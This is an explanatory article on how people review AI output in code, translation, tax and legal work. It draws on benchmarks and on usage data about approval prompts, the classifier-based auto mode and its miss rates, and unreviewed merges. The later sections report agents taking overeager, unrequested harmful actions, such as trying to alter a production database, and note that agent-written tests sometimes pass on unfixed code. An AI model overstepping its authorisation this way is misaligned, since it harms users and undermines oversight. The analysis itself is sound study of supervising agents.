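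An accountant who answered every question on a tax return before seeing the agent's answers would be preparing the return by hand. The accountant could instead answer only a few questions first, such as the client's filing status. The Minnesota experiment also gives some reason not to withhold AI from every early step, because students who had used it to summarise the sources did better in a later analysis that everyone completed without AI.

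In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues describe five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People were less likely to follow bad advice when an explanation made a difficult maze much easier to check, or when they were paid more for correct answers. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, as the decision models assume. It also supports showing the W-2 beside the wage figure. However, solving mazes is very different from applying tax law, and a bonus in an experiment is a much smaller incentive than the threat of a malpractice claim.

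Sarti and colleagues tested whether highlighting doubtful words helps translators. Six translators worked without highlights, and 18 saw highlights from one of three sources: places that earlier translators had changed, a model trained to find errors, or the translation system's uncertainty. With highlights, translators corrected 60 to 63 percent of the planted errors, compared with 44 percent without them.

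The gain is encouraging, but the experiment covered only 13 errors and six translators in each condition. Highlights based on the system's uncertainty marked all 13 errors in both languages, yet the translators who saw them corrected only 60 percent of the errors. Only two of those six translators corrected the missing negation, fewer than in the group with no highlights. Even when an error is highlighted, the translator has to take the warning seriously and work out what is wrong.

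Results for ordinary errors were inconsistent. In the Italian sample, the edited translations contained 6 major errors with highlights from earlier translators, 42 with highlights from the system's uncertainty, and 19 without highlights. In Dutch the figures were 32, 18 and 24. Each group had three translators, so differences between individuals could account for much of this variation. The highlights did not make people consistently faster, and most translators said they were not useful, with one describing them as "more of an eye distraction".

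Which code is highlighted may matter more than whether any code is highlighted. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave 30 programmers code completions with different highlights. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked code that a model predicted programmers would edit. Highlighting the code that the generating model had considered least probable did not help.

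Encountering AI errors might also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. But students who check more are also more likely to find invented citations, so the survey cannot show which came first. A firm could test the idea directly by planting errors in real work, as Yin and colleagues propose, and measuring whether reviewers catch more after learning what they missed.

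### From a single prompt to a finished document

An accountant would probably do better than 13.6 percent. A permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is doing something else, while an accountant has set aside time to review a return. The accountant also signs the return and can lose clients if it is wrong. In everyday use, people reject an agent's plans much more often than its individual commands, which may mean that they read plans more carefully.

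An accountant reviewing a finished tax return can also compare it with the client's documents, which makes errors easier to catch. A prompt may show a command without the files it would affect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a reviewer can appear ineffective when the interface has hidden the evidence needed to make a judgment.

A document also gives the reviewer more than one chance to become suspicious. Suppose a return contains three errors and the accountant has an independent 44 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is 82 percent, and a careful accountant who catches one will look harder for others. Without that closer search, the chance of catching all three is less than 9 percent.

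Documents are harder to review than commands for other reasons too. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong deduction can look ordinary. An omission leaves the reviewer nothing on the page to question. A long document also takes sustained attention, and the accountant may already have read dozens of returns that day.

The experiment by Sarti and colleagues is a closer match, because professionals reviewed whole documents and correcting errors was their job. The translators who had no highlights still missed more than half of the planted errors, even though the machine translations contained roughly one error per segment, often enough to keep them alert. An accountant whose agent gets 98 percent of returns right will review many returns in a row without finding an error, and the experiments on rare items suggest that this lowers the catch rate.

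None of these experiments used tax returns, so 44 percent is at best a rough guide for an accountant. In the earlier tax example, where 2 percent of returns are wrong, a 44 percent catch rate would make checking the best choice only if a missed error took up between about 29 and 66 hours. At a catch rate of 80 percent, the range was 16.6 to 183.5 hours.

A firm could measure how often its accountants catch errors by planting some in copies of past returns and mixing these with current work. It would need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If accountants catch 80 percent of errors, a test with 20 planted errors could easily give a result anywhere between 60 and 95 percent, while a test with 200 would usually come within six percentage points of the true rate. The planted errors should include omissions and plausible wrong judgments as well as mistyped wages, or the test will measure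 only how well accountants catch easy errors.

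## Error rates and ways of checking in code, translation, tax and law

Whether a catch rate of 44 percent is good enough depends on how many errors there are to catch. Researchers estimate the number of errors with benchmarks, sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Many benchmarks use the same methods that professionals use on real work, such as running tests or comparing a translation with its source, so their results also show which errors each method misses.

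### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check some things about generated code without reading it. A type checker examines the code without running it and reports mismatches, such as a function that expects a number but receives text. Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what was expected. Both are usually quick, and a team can repeat them after every change with very little effort. But a type checker cannot detect that a 10 percent discount should have been 15 percent, and a test will detect it only if someone thought to test the discount.

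SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, gives agents tasks from the history of real software projects. An agent passes if its code satisfies new tests for the feature and doesn't break existing functions. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

An audit led OpenAI to estimate that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so a pass rate of 80.3 percent can't be read as an error rate of about 20 percent. Some tests check for details missing from the instructions, so correct code fails. Others barely cover the feature, so unfinished code passes. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3 percent of all tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

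Even good tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers care about. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests of an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

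Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The rejection rate is probably lower for current models, since the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after feedback. The 68 percent figure will not go out of date as easily, because it reflects disagreement among experienced maintainers about what is acceptable. Any error rate for code therefore depends partly on who reviews it.

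*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to reflect maintainers' standards. One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but when a warning ran over several lines, it used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output does not detect the problem. But if a programmer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The benchmark counts this flaw as a reason to reject the model's code.

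In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Stronger models have come out since, and the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition, which built the benchmark, also sells a coding agent.

FrontierCode also checks the tests that agents write. It runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes on that code is no evidence that the fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in real projects in which agents tried to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Timing the program before and after the change would have been a better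 check.

Maintainers do not always act on warnings from automated tools. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied AI-generated Python changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, and found that maintainers merged 73.5 percent of them. Many of the merged changes introduced warnings from Pylint, a tool that flags poor style and likely mistakes, though they often removed old warnings too. Some introduced warnings from Bandit, which looks for security weaknesses, and maintainers merged them without visible discussion of security.

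Automating a maintainer's judgment takes a lot of time. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, including writing and refining the criteria. That makes sense for a benchmark used to mark thousands of attempts, but not for a single change, so someone usually still has to read the code. Reading it takes up some of the time that AI saves. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer on tasks when they used AI, according to METR (2026). METR considers its follow-up data unreliable because many developers now decline to join a study that might require them to work without AI.

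### Translations and the severity of their errors

To check a translation properly, someone has to read each sentence in both languages. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, translators spent more time on longer segments and on those with a larger share of highlighted words.

Translation companies and researchers often record errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which an annotator marks each error and gives it a type and a severity. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes one version, in which a major error usually counts for 5 points, most minor errors count for 1, and a minor slip in fluency or punctuation counts for 0.1. Severity scores are more informative than an error count, but they don't measure an error's consequences. A wrong dose in a medicine leaflet and a major mistake in a hotel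 description could both count for 5 points.

Annotators also miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit an earlier set of marks. This improved the results, mainly by adding errors that the first pass had missed, so an error rate from a single pass is probably too low. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between annotators varied substantially with the languages, the subject and the marking scheme. On some tasks, AI annotators agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

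*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) checks translations against specific rules instead of giving them overall quality scores. Volunteers wrote the rules and submitted examples that at least eight out of ten translation systems got wrong. One example says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. The Czech word "sestra" means a female nurse, so a translation that uses it fails, and all the leading systems shown in the paper for this sentence used it. The best model in the full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed all the rules on about 42 percent of the examples. This figure does not measure accuracy on ordinary documents, because the volunteers chose examples that most systems got wrong.

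The experiment also showed why such errors are hard to catch. The models' average pass rate was 7.3 percent when they saw only the text, 13 percent when they had to write their own rules first, and 89.8 percent when they were given the rules. They could usually translate correctly once they knew what to watch for, but they seldom worked that out themselves. Fluent speakers had a milder version of the same problem. They rated Gemini's translations at 77 out of 100 before reading the rules and 68 afterwards, while their rating of the human translations rose from 81 to 91.

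A translation firm could use this by giving its checker, human or AI, a short list of each document's risks. Checking cost more than translating, though, even with AI checkers. Zouhar and colleagues put the cost at about $0.20 to translate 1,000 examples and $1 to check them against their rules.

*LocQE* (2026) reports an internal study that is more representative of ordinary work. The final human translation beat raw machine output in 61 percent of comparisons, lost in 14 percent and tied in 25 percent. Reviewers would save a lot of time if they could recognise in advance the 39 percent of cases where human work made no improvement.

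### Letting a score decide which sentences people read

Quality estimation, the kind of scoring Phrase uses, is meant to recognise those cases automatically, so that people review only segments that score below a cut-off.

Garland and Berger explain how a firm can choose the cut-off. The firm takes a representative sample of its own translations, has people mark the segments that contain errors, and sorts the segments from worst score to best. It can then count, for each possible cut-off, how many segments people would have to review and how many faulty ones would skip review.

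They illustrate this with ten invented segments, six of which contain errors. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they are shown. The last column of this table instead applies the 44 percent catch rate for planted errors from the experiment by Sarti and colleagues:

| Review scores up to | Segments to review | Faulty segments left if reviewers catch all | Faulty segments left at a 44% catch rate |
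|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 3 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 95 | 6 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 99 | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 3.4 |

One of the faulty segments has a perfect score of 100, so it would go unreviewed under even the strictest cut-off short of full review. With the weaker reviewers, raising the cut-off from 93 to 100 more than triples the work but removes only about a third of the remaining errors. A firm in this position would probably gain more by helping its reviewers catch errors than by sending them more segments.

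Real estimators make many mistakes of their own. Garland and Berger tested several on data from a 2023 translation contest. The best estimator for Chinese to English gave a faulty segment a worse score than a correct one about 81 percent of the time when both came from the weakest of three translation systems, and 72 percent when both came from the strongest. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Better translation may therefore make the remaining errors harder to find automatically, although newer estimators could do better than those of 2023.

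The *Last Translation Benchmark* found that Comet QE 22, an estimator that needs no human translation for comparison, gave human translations a lower average score than the output of any machine. It also rated Google Translate, which passed about 2 percent of the examples, above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 42 percent. The benchmark consists of unusually difficult text and the estimator dates from 2022, but a firm that used it to decide which translations of such text needed review would send its reviewers the wrong ones.

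Estimators that predict how much a translator will change can also underrate serious errors that need only a small edit. Correcting a dose from 50 to 5 milligrams, for example, deletes a single character. *LocQE* therefore applies a large extra penalty when a reviewer had to correct a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated. Researchers now also treat the decision to skip review as a problem of its own, and the evaluation contest at WMT (2026), the main conference on machine translation, has a separate task for detecting segments without errors.

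### Three kinds of tax work

Headlines about AI and tax often mix up calculating a return, preparing one with conventional tax software, and answering questions about tax law. Good performance at one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance at the others.

In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock and colleagues gave models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns and asked them to work out the main form without a tax engine. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every marked line right on 32.35 percent of returns. It got 81 percent of individual lines right, but one mistake often caused errors in the lines that depended on it. When the marking allowed an error of $5 on each line, the share of correct returns rose to 52 percent, largely because models had calculated the tax from percentages instead of using the official table. These figures are now mainly of historical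 interest, and a tax engine would have prevented many of the mistakes.

*TaxLab*, a newer benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, is more realistic. An agent receives some of a taxpayer's information, IRS guidance and an empty workbook for a 2025 return. It has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. A certified public accountant reviewed all 55 cases and their correct returns, which the lab generated from 3,142 rules that each cite an official source.

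Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64.0 percent of the returns, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, on 81.8 percent. Fable got every key field right on at most 64.0 percent, so at least 17.8 percent of its returns had the correct outcome but a mistake in a key field. A preparer who checks only the refund or the amount owed would miss these mistakes, some of which could matter in an audit or in next year's return.

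DAPLab also traced the errors to particular tax issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average, and the stronger models generally made most of their errors on a few issues. This breakdown is more useful to a firm than the overall score, because the firm can have an accountant check every medical deduction and spend less time on items the agent nearly always gets right.

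Commercial products such as TaxGPT's usually leave the calculation to a tax engine. In Accounting Today's *"AI can't do accounting" benchmarks are asking the wrong question*, the vendor Accrual objects that benchmarks such as *TaxCalcBench* are of little use for judging this arrangement. The objection is fair, but the article gives no error rate for Accrual's product. Accrual measures how many steps a preparer needs to get from the agent's draft to the filed return. This is a useful measure of labour, but it counts the agent's errors as correct if the preparer misses them.

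Accrual adds that about a quarter of the files needed for a return are emails, notes and similar material rather than tax documents. It finds that many accounting firms have no accuracy standard for returns that people prepare. A firm that does not know its own error rate cannot tell whether an agent that gets 3 percent of returns wrong is more accurate than its staff.

The third kind of work is answering research questions. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, has 193 questions, mostly about US corporate tax. An agent can search the web, look up laws and fetch documents before it writes an answer with citations. Another model marks the answer against a list of checks written by tax experts, and an answer that fails an essential check scores zero. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64 percent. Calculations were the easiest category, with a top score of 87.97 percent.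 The hardest were forms and filings, with a top score of 73.18 percent, and disputes and precedents, with 71.08 percent.

The score includes credit for partly correct answers. Fable satisfied every check on only 49.22 percent of the questions, so about half of its answers lacked at least one element the experts wanted. Some of those gaps were minor, and a client might not have noticed them.

| Work | Source | Best result | What the figure counts |
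|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a return without a tax engine | Bock and colleagues | 32.35% | Returns with every marked line right |
| Preparing a return with IRS guidance and questions to the taxpayer | DAPLab | 64.0% | Returns with every key field right |
| Preparing a return with a tax engine | Accounting Today | No error rate given | Steps from draft to filed return |
| Answering research questions | Vals AI | 77.64% | Average score, with partial credit |
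| Answering research questions | Vals AI | 49.22% | Answers that satisfied every check |

Besides tracing figures to the client's documents, a preparer can compare a return with last year's. This can reveal an omission, such as a bank account that paid interest last year and is missing from this year's return, though it cannot reveal a new source of income that the client never mentioned.

Checking a research answer takes longer, partly because the answers are so long. The experts' reference answers in the *Tax Agent Bench* average 601 words, while Fable's average 2,366. At 240 words a minute, reading one of Fable's answers takes about ten minutes. At $200 an hour, that costs $33, not including time spent checking the cited sources, compared with about $13 for Fable to produce the answer.

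### A real case that does not support the argument

Lawyers face the same problem with legal research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools gave fabricated or wrong answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. The tested tools relied on older models, so the current rate may well be lower. *Tax Agent Bench* gives a more recent indication, since much of its work is legal research. In its disputes and precedents category, models must identify which rules and rulings apply to a given set of facts, and none scored above 71.08 percent. However, answers lose points for missing elements, so this result is not directly comparable with the rate Magesh and colleagues found.

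A lawyer can usually find out whether a case exists by searching for it in Westlaw or Lexis, the main US legal databases, but this check has occasionally failed. In 2023 a judge attached an invented decision to a ruling about the lawyers who had cited it, and both databases briefly included the full text of the fake. They have also sometimes linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation, so the lawyer has to confirm that the link leads to the case named in the draft.

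The UNC Law Library describes harder problems, in which the case is real but the quotation is invented, or the court did not decide what the draft claims. A search for the exact words will expose an invented quotation, but the lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Confirming that they all exist would take a lawyer 15 minutes at 30 seconds per case, while reading them closely enough to judge their relevance would take ten hours at 20 minutes per case. A firm that says it has "verified the citations" could mean either check. In May 2026, Florida's supreme court required filers to verify both that the authorities exist and that they are accurately cited.

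Automated tools can greatly shorten the first check, but they are less reliable at the second, as the many false alarms in the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggest. The citation score in *Tax Agent Bench* omits the second check and measures only the share of cited sources that are real and authoritative. An answer can get full marks for citations that do not support its conclusion, though it will probably lose points elsewhere if the conclusion is wrong.

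### How much time is left after the review

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from 2025, shows how much such checks reduce the savings from AI. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's. To estimate the time saved, the paper assumes that an expert reviews the AI's draft and does the task from scratch if the draft is not good enough:

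expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the review time, H the time an expert needs without AI, and w the share of drafts that are good enough. Experts averaged 404 minutes per task and 109 minutes per review. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work was at least as good as the expert's about 39 percent of the time. The expected time was therefore about 361 minutes, so working with GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Counting the model's time alone would have made it 90 times as fast.

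With these times, AI saves time only if more than 28 percent of its drafts are good enough, because otherwise the reviews take more time than the good drafts save. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time makes the work about 2.1 times as fast. A perfect model makes it only 3.6 times as fast, because someone still spends 109 minutes on each review.

The formula can underestimate the time saved, since an expert will often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also assumes, too optimistically, that the expert always recognises a bad draft. Suppose the expert recognises only 44 percent of GPT-5's inadequate drafts and releases the rest. The expected time falls to about 222 minutes, so the work looks 1.8 times as fast, but about 34 percent of the released work is inadequate. A firm that measures only hours would therefore rate careless reviewers as its most productive. Some of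 the drafts counted as inadequate may still be usable, because a draft can be worse than an expert's work and still be good enough.

### Why equally accurate systems need different checks

An accuracy score counts all errors equally, even though some cost a firm far more than others. Suppose one translation system gets 4 percent of segments wrong, and each error costs $1 to fix after delivery. Another gets 1 percent wrong, but a tenth of its errors are wrong doses that cost $10,000 each. The first system's errors cost an average of 4 cents per segment, while the second's cost more than $10. The firm might reasonably release the first system's output unread and have a translator check every number in the second's.

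Some errors are also easier for a reviewer to spot than others. If two research tools each get 10 percent of answers wrong, one that mostly invents cases is much easier to supervise than one that mostly omits real ones.

The best way to check a system also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of tax returns wrong at random, and the firm has it prepare every return twice. Both versions will be right for 81 percent of returns, exactly one will be wrong for 18 percent, and both will be wrong for 1 percent. An accountant who checks only the returns where the versions differ will see nearly all the problems while reading fewer than a fifth of the returns. If the agent instead misreads the same unusual form every time, the two versions will agree and comparing them will not reveal the error. The firm could still find the fault by testing the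 agent on that form, and could then send every return that includes the form to an accountant.

The inconsistency that Bock and colleagues found across repeated runs is closer to the first pattern. But one public question in the *Tax Agent Bench*, on how New York and California treat a tax credit for business partners, supports Catalini and colleagues' warning that different models can share errors. Of the 18 models that Vals AI ran on it, 12 scored zero, and 11 of those failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. This is only one question, but a firm that compared two of those 11 answers could easily have assumed that both were right because they agreed.

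## Usage records from deployed tools

Usage records come from people doing their own work, and people may behave differently in the last week before a filing deadline than they do in an experiment. A vendor can count how often its users approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or turn off its approval prompts, and anyone can look up whether a public pull request had a reviewer. But the records contain no planted errors, so they can't be used to calculate the share of errors that users catch.

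### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of data. The company can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but for agents that customers build on its models, it sees only separate tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message.

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling.

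The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it bigger tasks. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a *deployment overhang*. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50 percent success rate, so people have good reason to supervise the agent on tasks of that length.

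Turn length is also a poor measure of supervision, because a programmer may watch the agent throughout a 45-minute turn or accept the result of a 45-second turn without reading it.

### Approving more and interrupting more

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran it with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

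These two trends are compatible because a user who approves each action seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A new user sees the approval prompt and refuses. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off sees the agent editing the file and stops it. Both were paying attention, but only the experienced user's action counts as an interruption.

Anthropic takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they actively monitor the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the difference less weight, noting that these users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but about 91 percent of experienced users' turns still run without an interruption.

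Longer turns could also explain some of the rise. A user who interrupts once every 15 minutes of running time will interrupt about 5 percent of 45-second turns and nearly 10 percent of 90-second turns, without watching any more closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, while another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, such users supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns.

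The comparison doesn't show that individual users change with experience, either. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some users may just have taken a while to change the setting.

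The agent initiates some of the stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before an action. Such questions can prevent mistakes that a reviewer would struggle to see later, as with the home office question in the tax example. They don't help when the agent confidently misreads an instruction.

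Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the agent needing less help, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Prompts that people approve and plans that they reject

By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. It suspects that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

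The 97 percent figure alone is weak evidence for that. If only 1 percent of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The planted-command experiment is much better evidence because reviewers should have refused every planted command.

Anthropic's earlier figure for the approval rate was 93 percent. Any rise since then could be due to users becoming less careful or the agent proposing fewer bad commands.

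The gap between prompts and plans is more informative, since both appear in the same product. A user who rejects a plan has probably read at least part of it. But reasonable people can disagree about the choices in a plan, and a user may reject one just to ask for changes. So the 39 percent can't be treated as the rate at which users catch mistakes, though it does suggest that people engage more when they see one meaningful decision instead of many small ones.

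A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any Python program, which amounts to approving nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

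"Manual approval" is a loose description, because a programmer who leaves the prompts on may still never be asked to approve the riskiest commands if a rule written weeks earlier allows them.

### Automated approval becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Enterprise customers and developers who pay for direct access to the models still had to opt in. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those three plans.

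According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review by the classifier, because the programmer can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then rechecks whatever the filter flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision.

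The second stage makes the tool less annoying by cutting the share of harmless actions it blocks from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent. But it also makes the tool less safe, because it raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6 percent to the 17 percent that Resilient Cyber cites. That test had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

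In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The user would spot the mistake immediately, but auto mode does not prompt them for approval.

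The effect of the new default depends on what users did before. It adds a check for those who had switched off all prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them, and the classifier has since blocked something in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Users who read every prompt carefully lose that check, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for them. Users who had already set their own default kept it unless they agreed to switch, so some of those with the most to gain, who had made bypass mode their default, may see no change.

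Anthropic advises that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but this helps only if users notice when the advice applies. A programmer who thinks a session is routine has no reason to turn approval prompts back on. In one case from the company's incident log, an overeager agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

### Harm in sessions with human and automated approval

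Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

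These are shares of flagged sessions, and the rate among all sessions could look quite different. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode:

| Mode | Sessions flagged | Share with serious harm | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| Auto mode, flagged three times as often | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

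In the last row, auto mode causes more harm overall even though its percentage is lower. The two modes cause equal harm overall when the safety systems flag auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other mode. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for instance, blocked actions tend to trigger flags, because the classifier would then have already prevented the harm in many of the flagged sessions.

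The users also differed. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have had less access to production systems or been more careful. Some of the harmful commands in manually approved sessions may have passed under a broad rule without anyone seeing a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules, so part of its advantage could come from suspending them and not from the classifier judging better than a person.

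Shared errors, a problem Catalini and colleagues raise, can also make auto mode look safer than it is. The classifier and the grader are both AI models. If both fail to recognise the same kind of harm, the classifier lets the action through and the grader doesn't count it.

Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity. The gap is also consistent with the results of the planted-command experiment. Together, these findings make it fairly likely that auto mode prevents more harm than typical manual approval does. A better test would randomly assign users to one mode or the other and count the harm in all their sessions.

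### Whether an automated reviewer counts as supervision

An action that only a classifier has examined is autonomous, however good the classifier is. Who reviewed an action and how well they reviewed it are separate facts, and a firm needs to know both. The rule can seem perverse, since a tired programmer's click counts as supervision if they glanced at the command, while review by a classifier that catches far more does not. But even a classifier that may be very good at spotting dangerous commands can't account for a client's request last week to leave that database untouched, unless somebody told it.

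Engineers can supervise an agent's finished work without supervising each command it runs. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers then review the pull requests. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning. These releases are supervised only if the engineers actually read the pull requests.

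This works well when a person can undo whatever the agent did. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. A firm could require a person's approval for only these actions, and people might read the approval requests more carefully because there would be few of them.

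About 73 percent of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person where there was none. The model could also miss people, since a customer may review the agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic sees.

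When people review only finished work, that review matters more, and there may be more work to review. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of these users may have been more productive anyway, but a gain of that size would add to the competitive pressure to remove people from the process.

### Code merged without a recorded review

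Public pull requests show how often that final review is recorded. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, an index of agent activity on GitHub, covers merged pull requests in projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. Amplifying found that 44.3 percent of 230 such requests by agents had no human reviewer in the month to June 5, 2026, compared with 54.5 percent of 268 in July and August. A rise that large would rarely occur by chance if the requests were independent, but several may come from the same project, and Amplifying was still adding agents to the index.

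The earlier data show large differences between agents:

| Agent | Merged requests with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

Amplifying counts a reviewer only if that person is neither a bot nor the author of the request. When Copilot's agent opens a request under its own account, the programmer who asked for the work can count as the reviewer. A programmer who runs Claude Code on their own machine often opens the request under their own name, which makes them the author. Their own reading then doesn't count as a review, however careful it is, so these counts don't show that Claude Code's users are the least careful.

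A merge without a reviewer may still have been supervised, because the missing reviewer means only that GitHub has no record of a second person. If the author read the code before merging it, one person supervised the release, which is how many small projects have always worked. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of agent pull requests in which one person usually did all the reviewing, even in small teams with dozens of requests.

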